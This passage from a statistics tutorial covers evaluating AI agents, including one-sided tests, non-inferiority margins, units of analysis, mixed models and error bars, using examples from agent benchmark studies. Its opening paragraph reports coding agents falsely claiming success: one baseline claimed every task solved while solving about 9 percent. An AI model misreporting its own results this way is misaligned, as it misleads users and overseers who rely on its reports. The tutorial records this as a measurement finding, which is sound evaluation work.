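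The paper also tests how often each agent claimed success. With GPT-5-nano, the baseline Mini-SWE-Agent claimed success on every task and AnalysisAgent on 77 percent. A one-sided test in AnalysisAgent's favour can't detect this difference. Yet the difference reveals a serious fault in the baseline, because human checkers found that Mini-SWE-Agent had solved only 9 percent of the tasks, compared with 54 percent for AnalysisAgent. The paper does describe the false claims in its text.

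In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) predicted an effect and found the reverse in one scenario. Seven agents with different assigned values ranked three policy options, and a stronger model scored how faithfully each agent had argued from its values. Sela predicted that weighting the votes by these scores would preserve more disagreement, and tested this with one-sided signed-rank tests on 35 deliberations per scenario. The prediction held on child welfare. On housing, the weighting increased the winning option's average margin from 0.099 to 0.127 (p = 0.96) and reduced a measure of the diversity of views from 1.43 to 1.36 (p = 0.999). A two-sided test of that reduction would have given a p-value of about 0.002. Sela reports the reversal openly and calls it the central finding about the weighting, but one-sided tests in the predicted direction could not show that it was significant.

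*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), which simulates stock-trading agents, predicts which group will score higher and applies a one-sided Mann-Whitney test. It then checks that three effect sizes, including Cliff's delta, also point in the predicted direction. This check cannot fail after a significant result, because a one-sided p-value below 0.05 already requires the predicted group to score higher in more than half of the pairs.

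A preregistered experiment can still use a two-sided test. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), which was preregistered, showed coding agents how many tokens they had left and used two-sided tests on the share of runs that solved the task. Two-sided tests seem the better choice here, because a budget message could plausibly focus an agent's work or make it stop before solving the task.

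### A controller that was supposed to save money

Some agents delegate small decisions, such as whether to stop or to check their work, to a cheaper model. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* tested whether using one such model, Jev 1.13, would make an agent cheaper to run without making it less successful. The agent's main model was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and each Jev decision cost about $0.00008.

The agent consulted its controller after repeated failed commands, after repeated commands or output, when it asked to finish, and every ten steps. The controller could let the agent carry on, send it a fixed piece of advice such as to verify its work, let it finish, or abandon the run. The experiment had five arms, which differed only in the controller. One had no controller, one used fixed rules, one used the small language model Claude Haiku 5.5, and one used Jev. The fifth used a placebo that chose actions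 at random, with the same frequencies as Jev in earlier development runs.

Each arm attempted 21 held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times, for a total of 315 trials across all arms. The arms ran in random order within each round of attempts at a task. The cost ratios below are geometric means over tasks, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true ratio in about 95 percent of repeated experiments.

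| Controller | Pass rate | Mean cost per attempt | Cost ratio to no controller | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 | 1 | |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | $0.191 | 1.24 | 1.12 to 1.38 |
| Small language model | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.47 | 1.16 to 1.86 |
| Jev | 73.0% | $0.206 | 1.19 | 1.02 to 1.36 |
| Placebo | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.98 | 0.78 to 1.16 |

Jev raised the cost by 19 percent (p = 0.026) at an identical pass rate. A one-sided test for savings would have given a p-value of about 0.99 and led only to the conclusion that Jev was not cheaper. It would have led to the same conclusion about the placebo, which cost about the same as using no controller. The test would therefore have missed the study's most useful result, that Jev's choices raised the cost and random choices at the same moments did not.

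Knowing that the cost rose also made it possible to look for causes. Jev requested verification of finished work too often. In a replay of 53 finish requests from the arm without a controller, it did so for 29, although 87 percent of those runs had passed. Runs with Jev were also longer, averaging 16.0 steps against 13.3. No controller ever abandoned a run, the only action designed to save money.

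A researcher can't reverse the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the results. In the same data, Jev was more expensive than no controller on 15 of the 21 tasks. If each task is treated as a coin toss, the one-sided p-value for "Jev costs more" is 0.039 and the two-sided p-value is 0.078. Someone who had predicted a saving could not honestly report the 0.039. The study's own p-value is lower than 0.078 because it also accounts for the size of the differences.

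### Showing that success did not fall

A saving is worth little if the cheaper agent solves fewer tasks. A non-significant drop in success is poor reassurance, since a small study can easily miss a large drop. A *non-inferiority test* instead requires evidence that any drop is smaller than a margin $m$, which the researcher sets in advance. If $\Delta$ is the new system's success rate minus the old one's, the hypotheses are

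$$H_0: \Delta \le -m \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \Delta > -m$$

The researcher claims non-inferiority if the lower confidence bound for $\Delta$ is above $-m$. This question is one-sided by design. It also meets the condition about unexpected results, because the researcher makes the same decision whether the new system is equally good or much better.

The method is common in medicine. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The non-inferiority margin was an increase of 8 percentage points in the share of children who needed further treatment. The observed increase was 0.1 points, with a 90 percent interval from −3.8 to +3.9. The upper end of the interval was below 8, so the trial established non-inferiority.

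The decision-controller study set a non-inferiority margin of 10 points for the pass rate. The observed difference was zero and the one-sided 95 percent lower bound was −9.5 points, so the result narrowly met the criterion. The paper still does not claim non-inferiority and reports only "no evidence of a large drop", because 21 tasks are at the limit of what the design can resolve.

This caution is justified because each arm had 63 attempts, so a single attempt changes the pass rate by 1.6 points, three times the distance between the bound and the margin. The result also depends on the confidence level. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of agents that search for answers, uses a one-sided false-positive rate of 2.5 percent for its non-inferiority tests. At that rate, the controller study's lower bound would be −11.1 points and the test would fail. The margin is also generous, since it would allow the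 pass rate to fall from 73 to just above 63 percent.

A margin gives little protection if researchers compare it with the observed difference instead of the confidence bound. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), the preregistered rule required only that the observed difference in success be no worse than −2 points. The paper therefore adds a stricter check on the lower 95 percent bound. Two of the main models, Qwen and DeepSeek, pass with bounds of −1 and 0 points, but Kimi fails with a bound of −5 points, even though its success did not fall significantly.

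Failing a non-inferiority test is not evidence of harm either. *Stateful CARS* (2026) applied a margin of 0.10 to six versions of an agent experiment on the same 15 tasks. Four versions failed only because their intervals were wider than the margin, and the paper estimates that settling the question would take ten to a hundred times as many tasks.

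## Combining results across tasks and models

Most of the tests so far compare repeated runs of a single task, but a benchmark has many tasks. A researcher who finds a saving across them could claim that the new system is cheaper on these tasks, or that it is cheaper on tasks like these, including ones that nobody has run yet. The same runs usually provide much weaker evidence for the second claim.

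A team that runs the same four jobs every night needs only the first claim. Its tasks are fixed and only the cost of further runs is uncertain, so the runs are the sample. A researcher who recommends a scaffold to other people needs the second claim. Those people have different tasks, on which the saving may differ, so the tasks are the sample. The *unit of analysis* is what a calculation counts as one independent observation, which is the run for the first claim and the task for the second.

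*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) explicitly treats its tasks as fixed because every experiment used the same ones. To estimate uncertainty, it randomly redraws only the runs within each task. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that tune machine-learning models, instead averages three runs per task and then redraws the tasks. For agents that ran only once, it warns that the resulting interval reflects the choice of tasks and not the variation between runs.

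The two approaches can also be mixed. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, built a benchmark of 387 scenarios in 15 simulated phone apps. They picked the apps deliberately, so they treat them as fixed and redraw only the scenarios within each app. Their intervals apply to new scenarios in these 15 apps, but not to other apps.

Even the second claim is limited, because a test that treats tasks as the sample assumes that they resemble a random draw from the work the reader cares about, and benchmark designers rarely choose tasks that way.

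### Twelve runs or four tasks

In this invented example, a baseline and a new system each attempt four tasks three times. Costs are normalised so that the baseline's mean cost is 1 on every task.

| Task | Baseline runs | New system's runs | New system's mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.10 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.10 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
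| 3 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.10 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.10 | 1.20, 1.25, 1.30 | 1.25 | +0.25 |

The common analysis pools the runs across tasks and compares the new system's 12 with the baseline's 12. The new system's nine runs on the first three tasks each cost less than any baseline run, and its three runs on the fourth each cost more than any baseline run. $U$ is therefore 3 × 12 = 36, compared with an expected 72 if the systems did not differ. The one-sided p-value is about 0.02, which looks like good evidence of a saving.

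When the task is the unit, the only observations are the four differences in the last column. If the systems did not differ on tasks of this kind, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign the signs, and four of them give a total at least as low as the observed −0.55, so the p-value is 4/16, or 0.25.

Suppose that each system runs each task ten times and the costs follow the same pattern. The pooled test now compares 40 runs per system, and its p-value falls to about 0.00006. The task-level p-value is still 0.25, because the extra runs only confirm that the new system is cheaper on three of these tasks and more expensive on the fourth, without adding information about other tasks.

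Treating related observations as independent is called *pseudoreplication*. *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils* gives an example from biology. A butterfly lands on one plant species and lays 50 eggs, then lands on another species and lays 50 more. Counting eggs gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 40 to 60 percent for the butterfly's preference for the first species. Counting landings gives 1 to 99 percent, which is more appropriate, since the butterfly made only two choices.

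This mistake, called pseudoreplication, is common in biology. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12 percent of the neuroscience papers examined and suspected it in another 36 percent. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed experiments that treated parent animals and measured the offspring. Only 22 percent used the correct unit, 46 percent had pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

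### Why normalising does not help

Normalising makes the tasks equally expensive for the baseline, but the new system's saving can still differ between tasks. In the example, its costs lie between 0.60 and 0.70 on the first task and between 1.20 and 1.30 on the fourth, so one run of a task closely predicts the others. Dividing all of a task's runs by the same noisy baseline mean makes them even more correlated.

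The *intraclass correlation* $\rho$ measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. For estimating a system's average cost over tasks of this kind, $n$ runs on each of $T$ tasks are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Tn}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. For the new system $\rho$ is about 0.97, so its 12 runs are worth 4.1 independent observations. With ten runs per task, its 40 runs are still worth only 4.1.

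Real correlations can be much lower. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in simulated workspaces, measured a correlation of 0.48 between the scores of repeated runs in a pilot. At that value, 12 runs in total across four tasks would be worth about six independent observations, and 40 runs would be worth between seven and eight. More runs on the same four tasks could never raise the total above 4/0.48, or about 8.3. D'Oro and colleagues report that intervals that ignore such correlations are far too narrow on realistic benchmark structures.

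Pooling runs after adjusting for task difficulty is fine when the question is only how much runs vary. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) subtracts each task's mean score before pooling to separate differences between configurations from noise between runs. Even after this adjustment, the runs still come from the same few tasks.

### Testing a claim about these tasks

For fixed tasks, the right test compares runs only within each task and then combines the results. This is a *stratified test*, and the version based on ranks works as follows:

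1. For each task, calculate the Mann-Whitney statistic $U$ for the new system.
2. Add up the values of $U$.
3. Rearrange the runs between the two systems in every possible way, but only within each task.
4. The p-value is the share of rearrangements with a total at least as low as the observed one.

In the example, the four values of $U$ are 0, 0, 0 and 9, so the total is 9. Each task has 20 possible arrangements, so the four tasks together have 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations. For one task, the numbers of arrangements that give $U$ = 0, 1, 2, ..., 9 are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Combining these counts over four tasks gives 4,982 combinations with a total of 9 or less, so the one-sided p-value is 4,982/160,000, or 0.031.

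If the number of runs varies between tasks, a simple sum gives too much weight to tasks with many runs. Ten runs against ten produce 100 pairs, while three against three produce nine. The *van Elteren test* corrects for this by dividing each task's $U$ by the number of runs plus one. For $m_t$ runs of one system and $n_t$ of the other on task $t$, the statistic is

$$V = \sum_t \frac{U_t}{m_t + n_t + 1}$$

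The larger task then has about four times the influence of the smaller one instead of 11 times. When every task has the same number of runs, as in the example, the van Elteren test and the simple sum give the same result.

With ten runs per task, the stratified p-value would fall to about 0.0001. The smaller p-value is legitimate for a claim about these four tasks, because more runs do provide evidence about what they cost. But a significant result means only that the new system tends to be cheaper across the four tasks taken together. On the fourth task, all of the new system's runs cost more than the baseline's.

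Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) tested both claims on the same data in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*. They ran an agent on 43 vaguely worded slide-editing tasks, three times each with a recorded demonstration whose steps were grouped under subgoals and three times each without one. A permutation test that shuffled the condition labels within each task used all 129 runs per condition and gave a two-sided p-value of 0.034. They also counted a task as solved if at least two of its three runs succeeded. By that measure, the demonstrations raised the success rate from 76.7 to 90.7 percent, with six tasks improving and none getting worse, and McNemar's exact test gave a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. Both p-values are below 0.05, so the finding does not depend on whether the tasks are treated as fixed.

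### A robot study that pools over positions

In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested SCOUT, a method that lets a robot revise its beliefs about an object after a failed attempt. The robot had to lift or push a bar with a hidden weight at the left, centre or right. They ran ten trials of each method at each position and counted the attempts until success, capped at ten.

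The SCOUT evaluation pooled trials across positions and used a two-sided Mann-Whitney test to compare 30 trials of SCOUT with 30 of the same type of policy without adaptation. SCOUT needed an average of 2.17 attempts to lift the bar, compared with 3.27 without adaptation (p = 0.035). For pushing, it needed an average of 2.90 attempts, compared with 5.60 (p = 0.005 after correction for running two tests).

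Li and colleagues argue that pooling is fair because every position contributed ten trials to each method, so no position could favour either one. This argument is sound for a claim about these three positions. But the pooled test also compares trials at the left with trials at the right, which adds noise if one position is harder, so a stratified test would usually be more sensitive. They also report each position separately, and SCOUT's average was lower in all six combinations of task and position.

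However, a balanced design still has only three positions, not 30. If the claim were about a weight placed anywhere along the bar, each task would provide three observations, and the lowest possible one-sided p-value would be 1/2³, or 0.125. The same limit applies to the physics-library study in the first section, which had only three tasks.

### Testing a claim about new tasks

For new tasks, the first step is always to average the runs in each cell and calculate one difference per task. The extra runs make each difference more precise but do not count as extra tasks.

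The *sign-flip test*, which gave a p-value of 0.25 in the example, then adds up the differences and counts how many of the $2^T$ combinations of signs give a total at least as low. It assumes that the differences would be symmetric around zero if the systems did not differ. The test also works with log ratios, which suit costs better. On that scale, means of 0.80 and 1.25 are equally far from 1. Using log ratios in the example, three of the 16 combinations are at least as favourable as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.19.

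The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also flips signs, but replaces the sizes of the differences with ranks. The sizes 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35 have ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. Only the fourth task has a positive difference, and its rank is 2.5, so the sum of the positive ranks is 2.5. Four of the 16 combinations of signs give a sum of 2.5 or less, so the p-value is again 0.25. A single task with a huge difference has less influence on this test, which is an advantage or a drawback for the same reasons as with the Mann-Whitney test.

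Both tests have a smallest attainable one-sided p-value of $1/2^T$, however large the saving and however many runs each task has:

| Tasks | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

To claim a saving on new tasks with these tests, a researcher needs at least five tasks for a one-sided test or six for a two-sided one, and the new system must do better on all of them.

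The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data. *ClawsBench* first averages the runs of each task. It then draws as many tasks as the original set contains, with repetition allowed, and averages their values. It repeats the draw 10,000 times and takes the middle 95 percent of these averages as the confidence interval. The example has only four tasks, so all 256 possible ordered draws can be computed without random sampling. The interval for the average difference runs from −0.31 to +0.125, so the new system could be anywhere from 31 percent cheaper to 12.5 percent more expensive.

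With few tasks, the bootstrap understates uncertainty. If the new system had been cheaper on all four tasks, every redraw would have shown a saving and the interval would have excluded zero, although the sign-flip test's p-value could not have gone below 0.0625. A bootstrap p-value can even be exactly zero. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) marks such zeros with an asterisk and explains that they mean only that none of 5,000 redraws fell on the other side of zero.

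The choice of method can also determine whether a borderline result counts as statistically significant. For one comparison in *The Organization of Inference* (2026), the 95 percent interval from a bootstrap over tasks was −0.158 to −0.008, which excludes zero, while the sign-flip test gave p = 0.056. The study reports both and calls the result borderline.

### The execute_code study

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* uses the task as the unit of analysis throughout. It tests whether an agent is cheaper to run with a single tool that executes code than with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Claude Code and Codex CLI each attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 software issues from SWE-bench, three times with each of three tool sets: the agent's default tools, a command line without the editing tools, and code execution alone.

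The study averages the three runs in each cell, takes the difference between two tool sets on each task, and applies a two-sided signed-rank test to the 93 or 100 differences. The results below compare code execution alone with the cheaper of the other two tool sets.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in mean cost | Tasks on which code execution was cheaper | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | 85 of 93 | < 0.000001 |
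| Computation | Codex CLI | −6.7% | 48 of 93 | 0.25 |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | +14.4% | 44 of 100 | 0.12 |
| SWE-bench | Codex CLI | −19.9% | 76 of 100 | < 0.000001 |

Using fewer observations did not make the test weak, because comparing the tool sets on the same task removes the large differences in cost between tasks. The study found that several results were significant only because of this pairing. It also reports that costs vary between tasks by about ten times the standard error of the paired difference. That ratio is less persuasive, since the standard error of a mean over 100 tasks is by definition a tenth of the standard deviation.

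The simple average of the four percentages is a saving of about 9 percent, which doesn't describe any of the four rows. On SWE-bench, the restriction saved a fifth of the cost with one agent and may have raised it with the other, Claude Code. On the 49 SWE-bench tasks that Claude Code usually solved with every tool set, code execution cost only 4.1 percent more, so most of the extra money was spent on harder tasks.

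### Units larger than a task

Sometimes even tasks are not independent. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested whether agents can use facts from earlier sessions. They generated sessions in series of four to six that share customers and facts, so their bootstrap resamples whole series.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested agents in simulated apps before and after adding hazards such as misleading messages. Their bootstrap resamples 618 tasks and keeps all versions of a task together. These tasks are three instances of each of 206 scenarios, so if an agent tends to succeed or fail on all three instances, resampling whole scenarios would give wider and more realistic intervals.

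A good unit to resample is the largest group within which results are likely to be similar for a shared reason. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) resamples tasks rather than individual runs because all attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment. The same reasoning applies to issues from one code repository or questions about one document.

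### Mixed models

A *mixed model*, also called a hierarchical or multilevel model, analyses the individual runs while allowing for differences between tasks. For run $r$ of task $i$,

$$y_{ir} = \mu + a_i + (\beta + b_i)\,x_{ir} + e_{ir}$$

Here $x_{ir}$ is 1 for the new system and 0 for the baseline, $\mu$ is the baseline's average cost, and $\beta$ is the average effect of the new system. The term $a_i$ is how much task $i$'s cost differs from the average, $b_i$ is how much the new system's effect on that task differs from $\beta$, and $e_{ir}$ is the noise of a single run.

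Many analyses include $a_i$, the *random intercept*, but leave out $b_i$, the *random slope*. This amounts to assuming that the new system has the same effect on every task, which brings the pseudoreplication back when there are repeated runs. In the four-task example, a model without $b_i$ gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02, the same as pooling. With ten runs per task, the p-value falls below 0.0001. A model with $b_i$ gives 0.19 in both cases.

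*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) keeps the random slope in every model. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) uses random intercepts for tasks and adds a bootstrap over 56 task-level differences, which doesn't assume a constant effect. In neuroscience, Aarts, Dolan and colleagues also recommend models that measure how much an effect varies, to prevent false positives (*Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, 2015).

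For a balanced experiment, a mixed model with a random slope gives the same answer as a paired t-test on the task means, so the t-test is enough. Mixed models are more useful when tasks have different numbers of runs, when some cells are missing, or when the researcher wants to include task type or several models at once.

With few tasks, however, the model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. It usually assumes the $b_i$ are drawn from a bell curve, and four tasks are too few to confirm that shape or estimate its width well. The *Kenward-Roger* method, which the code-review study uses, adjusts the test for the small number of tasks but still assumes the bell curve.

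Pass-or-fail data are usually analyzed with a logistic mixed model, which models the logarithm of the odds of success. In the code-review study, the runs in 81.9 percent of the cells either all succeeded or all failed. The log odds are infinite in both cases, so the model could not produce finite estimates for those tasks. The study instead used a linear model of the probability of success.

### How unequal run counts reverse a result

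Pooling gives each task a weight equal to its number of runs. Suppose someone wants to check the odd result on the fourth task, so the new system runs it 12 times instead of three, and its costs there still average 1.25. Its pooled mean rises to 1.03, which makes it look 3 percent more expensive than the baseline, although the average of its four task means is still 0.86. The share of pairs in which it is cheaper drops from 75 to 43 percent, so the Mann-Whitney test changes direction too.

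The reversal can be complete when a researcher compares two new systems, both normalised to the same baseline:

| | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost on task 1 | 0.50 (2 runs) | 0.60 (8 runs) |
| Mean cost on task 2 | 0.90 (8 runs) | 1.00 (2 runs) |
| Mean of all ten runs | 0.82 | 0.68 |

F is cheaper on both tasks but looks more expensive overall, because most of its runs were on the task where neither system saves much. This is *Simpson's paradox*. Few researchers would plan such an uneven split of runs, but crashes, time limits and lost records can remove more runs from one system than from the other.

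Averaging within tasks first prevents the reversal, since every task then has the same weight. D'Oro and colleagues do this for apps, and *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of finance questions, does it for types of task. But the result then depends on how someone divided up the benchmark, since splitting one app into two would double its influence.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off for tests that detect whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. They compare the original and compressed models on each question and combine the results across six benchmarks. Their pooled test gives every question the same weight, so regrouping the questions doesn't change the result. It works best when accuracy drops on all the benchmarks, and it can miss a drop on one small benchmark. For one compressed version of Llama-3.1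 8B, the pooled test gave p = 0.21, while a test of the largest drop on any single benchmark gave p = 0.014.

Any combined figure should therefore come with a table or plot of the results for each task. In the four-task example, the average saving of 14 percent would mislead someone whose work resembles the fourth task, where the new system costs 25 percent more.

### From tasks to models

Likewise, the claim that a scaffold saves money can be about the three models in an experiment or about models in general. For the general claim, the models are the sample, and with only three the smallest one-sided p-value from a sign-flip test is again 0.125, however many tasks are run. Models are also a poor random sample, because researchers choose them for price or popularity and several may come from one developer.

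Liu and Han show how much a conclusion can depend on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B on 445 coding tasks, the OpenCode harness solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks than the other two harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode solved 14 percentage points more than mini-SWE-agent. A study that used only one of these models could have recommended or rejected OpenCode, depending on which model it used.

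Before averaging over models, Liu and Han test whether the models' results agree, using *Cochran's Q*, which compares the spread of the results with the spread that chance would produce. On the larger task set, the four models' results clearly differed for both comparisons with OpenCode (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001), so they give no average for either. For Claude Code against mini-SWE-agent, p was 0.06, and they report an average difference of 0.2 points (90 percent interval −0.9 to +1.2). They state that this result applies only to the average of these four models, which is wise because a p-value of 0.06 from four models is hardly evidence that their results agree.

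Another check is to repeat the analysis leaving out one model at a time. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* reports this check alongside its pooled and per-model results. If the pooled effect disappears when one model is left out, it depends on that model.

Testing more models makes a general claim more plausible. Lia and Dipta tested 16, and the hazards reduced every model's success rate, with the average falling from 69.5 to 31.3 percent. They handle the two kinds of uncertainty separately, resampling tasks for averages and using sign tests for counts of models. If the 16 models were independent, the chance of all of them getting worse by luck would be 1 in 65,536. The models are not fully independent, since three are versions of GPT-5.6 and three of Qwen3.5, but such a consistent result would be convincing even with half as many.

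Scaffolds can limit a claim about models in the same way. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks to find out how reliably they rank models. *Reliability* here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models:

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T\, n_S}}$$

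The variance $\sigma_M^2$ comes from lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ from models being suited to particular tasks, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ from models being suited to particular scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ from everything else. The benchmark has $n_T$ tasks and $n_S$ scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the two terms that contain $n_T$ but leaves $\sigma_{MS}^2/n_S$ unchanged.

Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems (a model with its own scaffold) and between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each. Hardy and colleagues calculate that where the shortage of scaffolds is the main source of uncertainty, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1.

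## Reporting uncertainty with standard deviations, standard errors and intervals

A confidence interval shows how large a difference is and how precisely the runs measured it. In *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, Motulsky (2014) gives two simulated experiments that both have a p-value of 0.001. In one, with 135 observations per group, the means are 100 and 102, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 0.8 to 3.2. In the other, with three observations per group, the means are 100 and 135, and the interval is 24 to 46. The intervals show that the first effect is small and the second is large, which can't be seen from the p-values.

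Papers usually express uncertainty with a ± sign or an error bar, which can stand for a standard deviation, an SEM or a confidence interval. For the new system's five costs in the Mann-Whitney example, with a mean of $0.93, these are:

| Statistic | Question | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | How much do single runs vary? | $0.157 |
| SEM | How far is the mean of five runs likely to be from the long-run mean? | $0.070 |
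| 95% confidence interval | Which long-run means fit these runs reasonably well? | $0.74 to $1.12 |

The interval extends a certain number of SEMs on either side of the mean:

$$\text{SEM} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.157}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.070, \qquad \bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\text{SEM} = 0.93 \pm 2.78 \times 0.070$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, so this is called a *t-interval*.

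More runs shrink the SEM but not the standard deviation. With 100 runs, the standard deviation would still be about 16 cents, while the SEM would be less than 2 cents. Someone budgeting for a single run needs the standard deviation. If the costs are normally distributed, a 95 percent range for the next run is $0.93 \pm 2.78 \times 0.157 \times \sqrt{1 + 1/5}$, or $0.45 to $1.41, which is much wider than the interval for the mean.

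### What few runs do to the bars

With many runs, the mean ± 1 SEM contains the true mean about 68 percent of the time, and the mean ± 1.96 SEM contains it 95 percent of the time. With few runs, both intervals contain it less often, because the standard deviation is a rough estimate. For example, if five runs have a standard deviation of $0.157, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about $0.09 to $0.45. When the runs happen to lie close together, the interval is too narrow. The t multiplier compensates for this by widening the interval when there are few runs.

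| Runs | ± 1 SEM contains the true mean | ± 1.96 SEM contains it | Correct multiplier for 95% | Half-width in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 81% | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 61% | 86% | 3.18 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 63% | 88% | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 66% | 92% | 2.26 | 0.72 |

These figures assume normally distributed costs. If the standard deviation is 30 percent of the mean, increasing the number of runs from three to five narrows the interval from ±75 percent to ±37 percent.

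With three runs, the interval can include impossible values. System A's runs on the build task in the first section cost $4, $5 and $9, which gives a t-interval of −$0.57 to $12.57. The checklist of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which *ACED-Bench* (2026) reproduces, warns against symmetric error bars that include impossible values. Calculating the interval on the logarithms of the costs and converting back gives $1.99 to $15.98. This interval is for the geometric mean, $5.65, and can't go below zero. It is still so wide that we can learn little about the task's long-run cost from the three runs.

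### Overlapping bars

Readers often conclude that two systems differ if their error bars don't overlap. For SEM bars this is wrong. Suppose two systems have the same SEM and their bars just touch. The means are then 2 SEMs apart, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ SEMs, so

$$t = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2}} = 1.41$$

When two systems' standard-error bars are equal in length and just touch, a two-sided t-test gives a p-value of 0.23 with three runs per system and 0.20 with five. Even with ten runs, *Error bars* (Krzywinski and Altman, 2013) reports a p-value of 0.17.

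Readers often make the opposite mistake with 95 percent intervals, taking overlap to mean that the difference isn't significant. In the five-against-five example, the intervals are $0.97 to $1.42 for A and $0.74 to $1.12 for B. They overlap by 15 cents, yet Welch's t-test gives p = 0.04. Checking for overlap in effect adds the two SEMs, $0.081 and $0.070, to get $0.151. The standard error of the difference is only $0.107, because independent errors partly cancel. When two 95 percent intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.005.

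Few researchers can judge by eye how far apart two means with error bars must be for a p-value of 0.05. Krzywinski and Altman cite a survey in which only 22 percent of respondents came within a factor of two of the right distance. Bars that show 83 percent intervals would touch at about that p-value, but hardly anyone uses them.

Reporting the interval for the difference itself is simpler. B's average saving is $0.266, with a standard error of $0.107. Welch's degrees of freedom give a multiplier of 2.31, so the 95 percent interval is 0.266 ± 2.31 × 0.107, or $0.02 to $0.51. The saving may be anywhere from trivial to about 40 percent of A's cost.

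### An SEM needs a unit

An SEM means nothing until the paper names what it counted. In the four-task example from the previous section, the new system's mean normalised cost is 0.86, and the same 12 runs give three different SEMs:

| What varies | SEM | 95% t-interval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, with the four tasks fixed | 0.014 | 0.83 to 0.90 |
| Runs, pooled over the tasks | 0.070 | 0.71 to 1.02 |
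| Tasks | 0.133 | 0.44 to 1.29 |

The first row uses only the spread between runs of the same task, so it describes the average cost on these four tasks. It leaves out the noise in the baseline's costs, which would roughly double the SEM to 0.03. The last row uses the four task means as the sample, so it describes the average over tasks of this kind. Its interval includes 1, so the data are consistent with no saving. The SEM of the pooled result, 0.86 ± 0.07, is too large for the average on these four tasks and too small for the average over tasks of this kind, even though a plot of it looks like a clear saving.

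Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the benchmark, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on all similar questions. They conclude that evaluators must calculate the two differently.

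A study of small coding agents shows how much this matters for success rates. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran an agent built on the model Gemma 4 E4B four times on each of 128 software issues, and it solved about 19.5 percent of the 512 runs. The usual *binomial formula* for the standard error of a success rate $p$ over $N$ runs gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.195 \times 0.805}{512}} = 0.0175$$

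or 1.75 percentage points. This treats every run as having the same chance of success. In fact, over two sessions of four runs each, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved ten, so only the other 35 contributed any variation between runs. Using the variation within tasks, Nguyen estimated a standard error of 1.01 points. The totals of the two sessions differed by 1.17 points, which fits that estimate.

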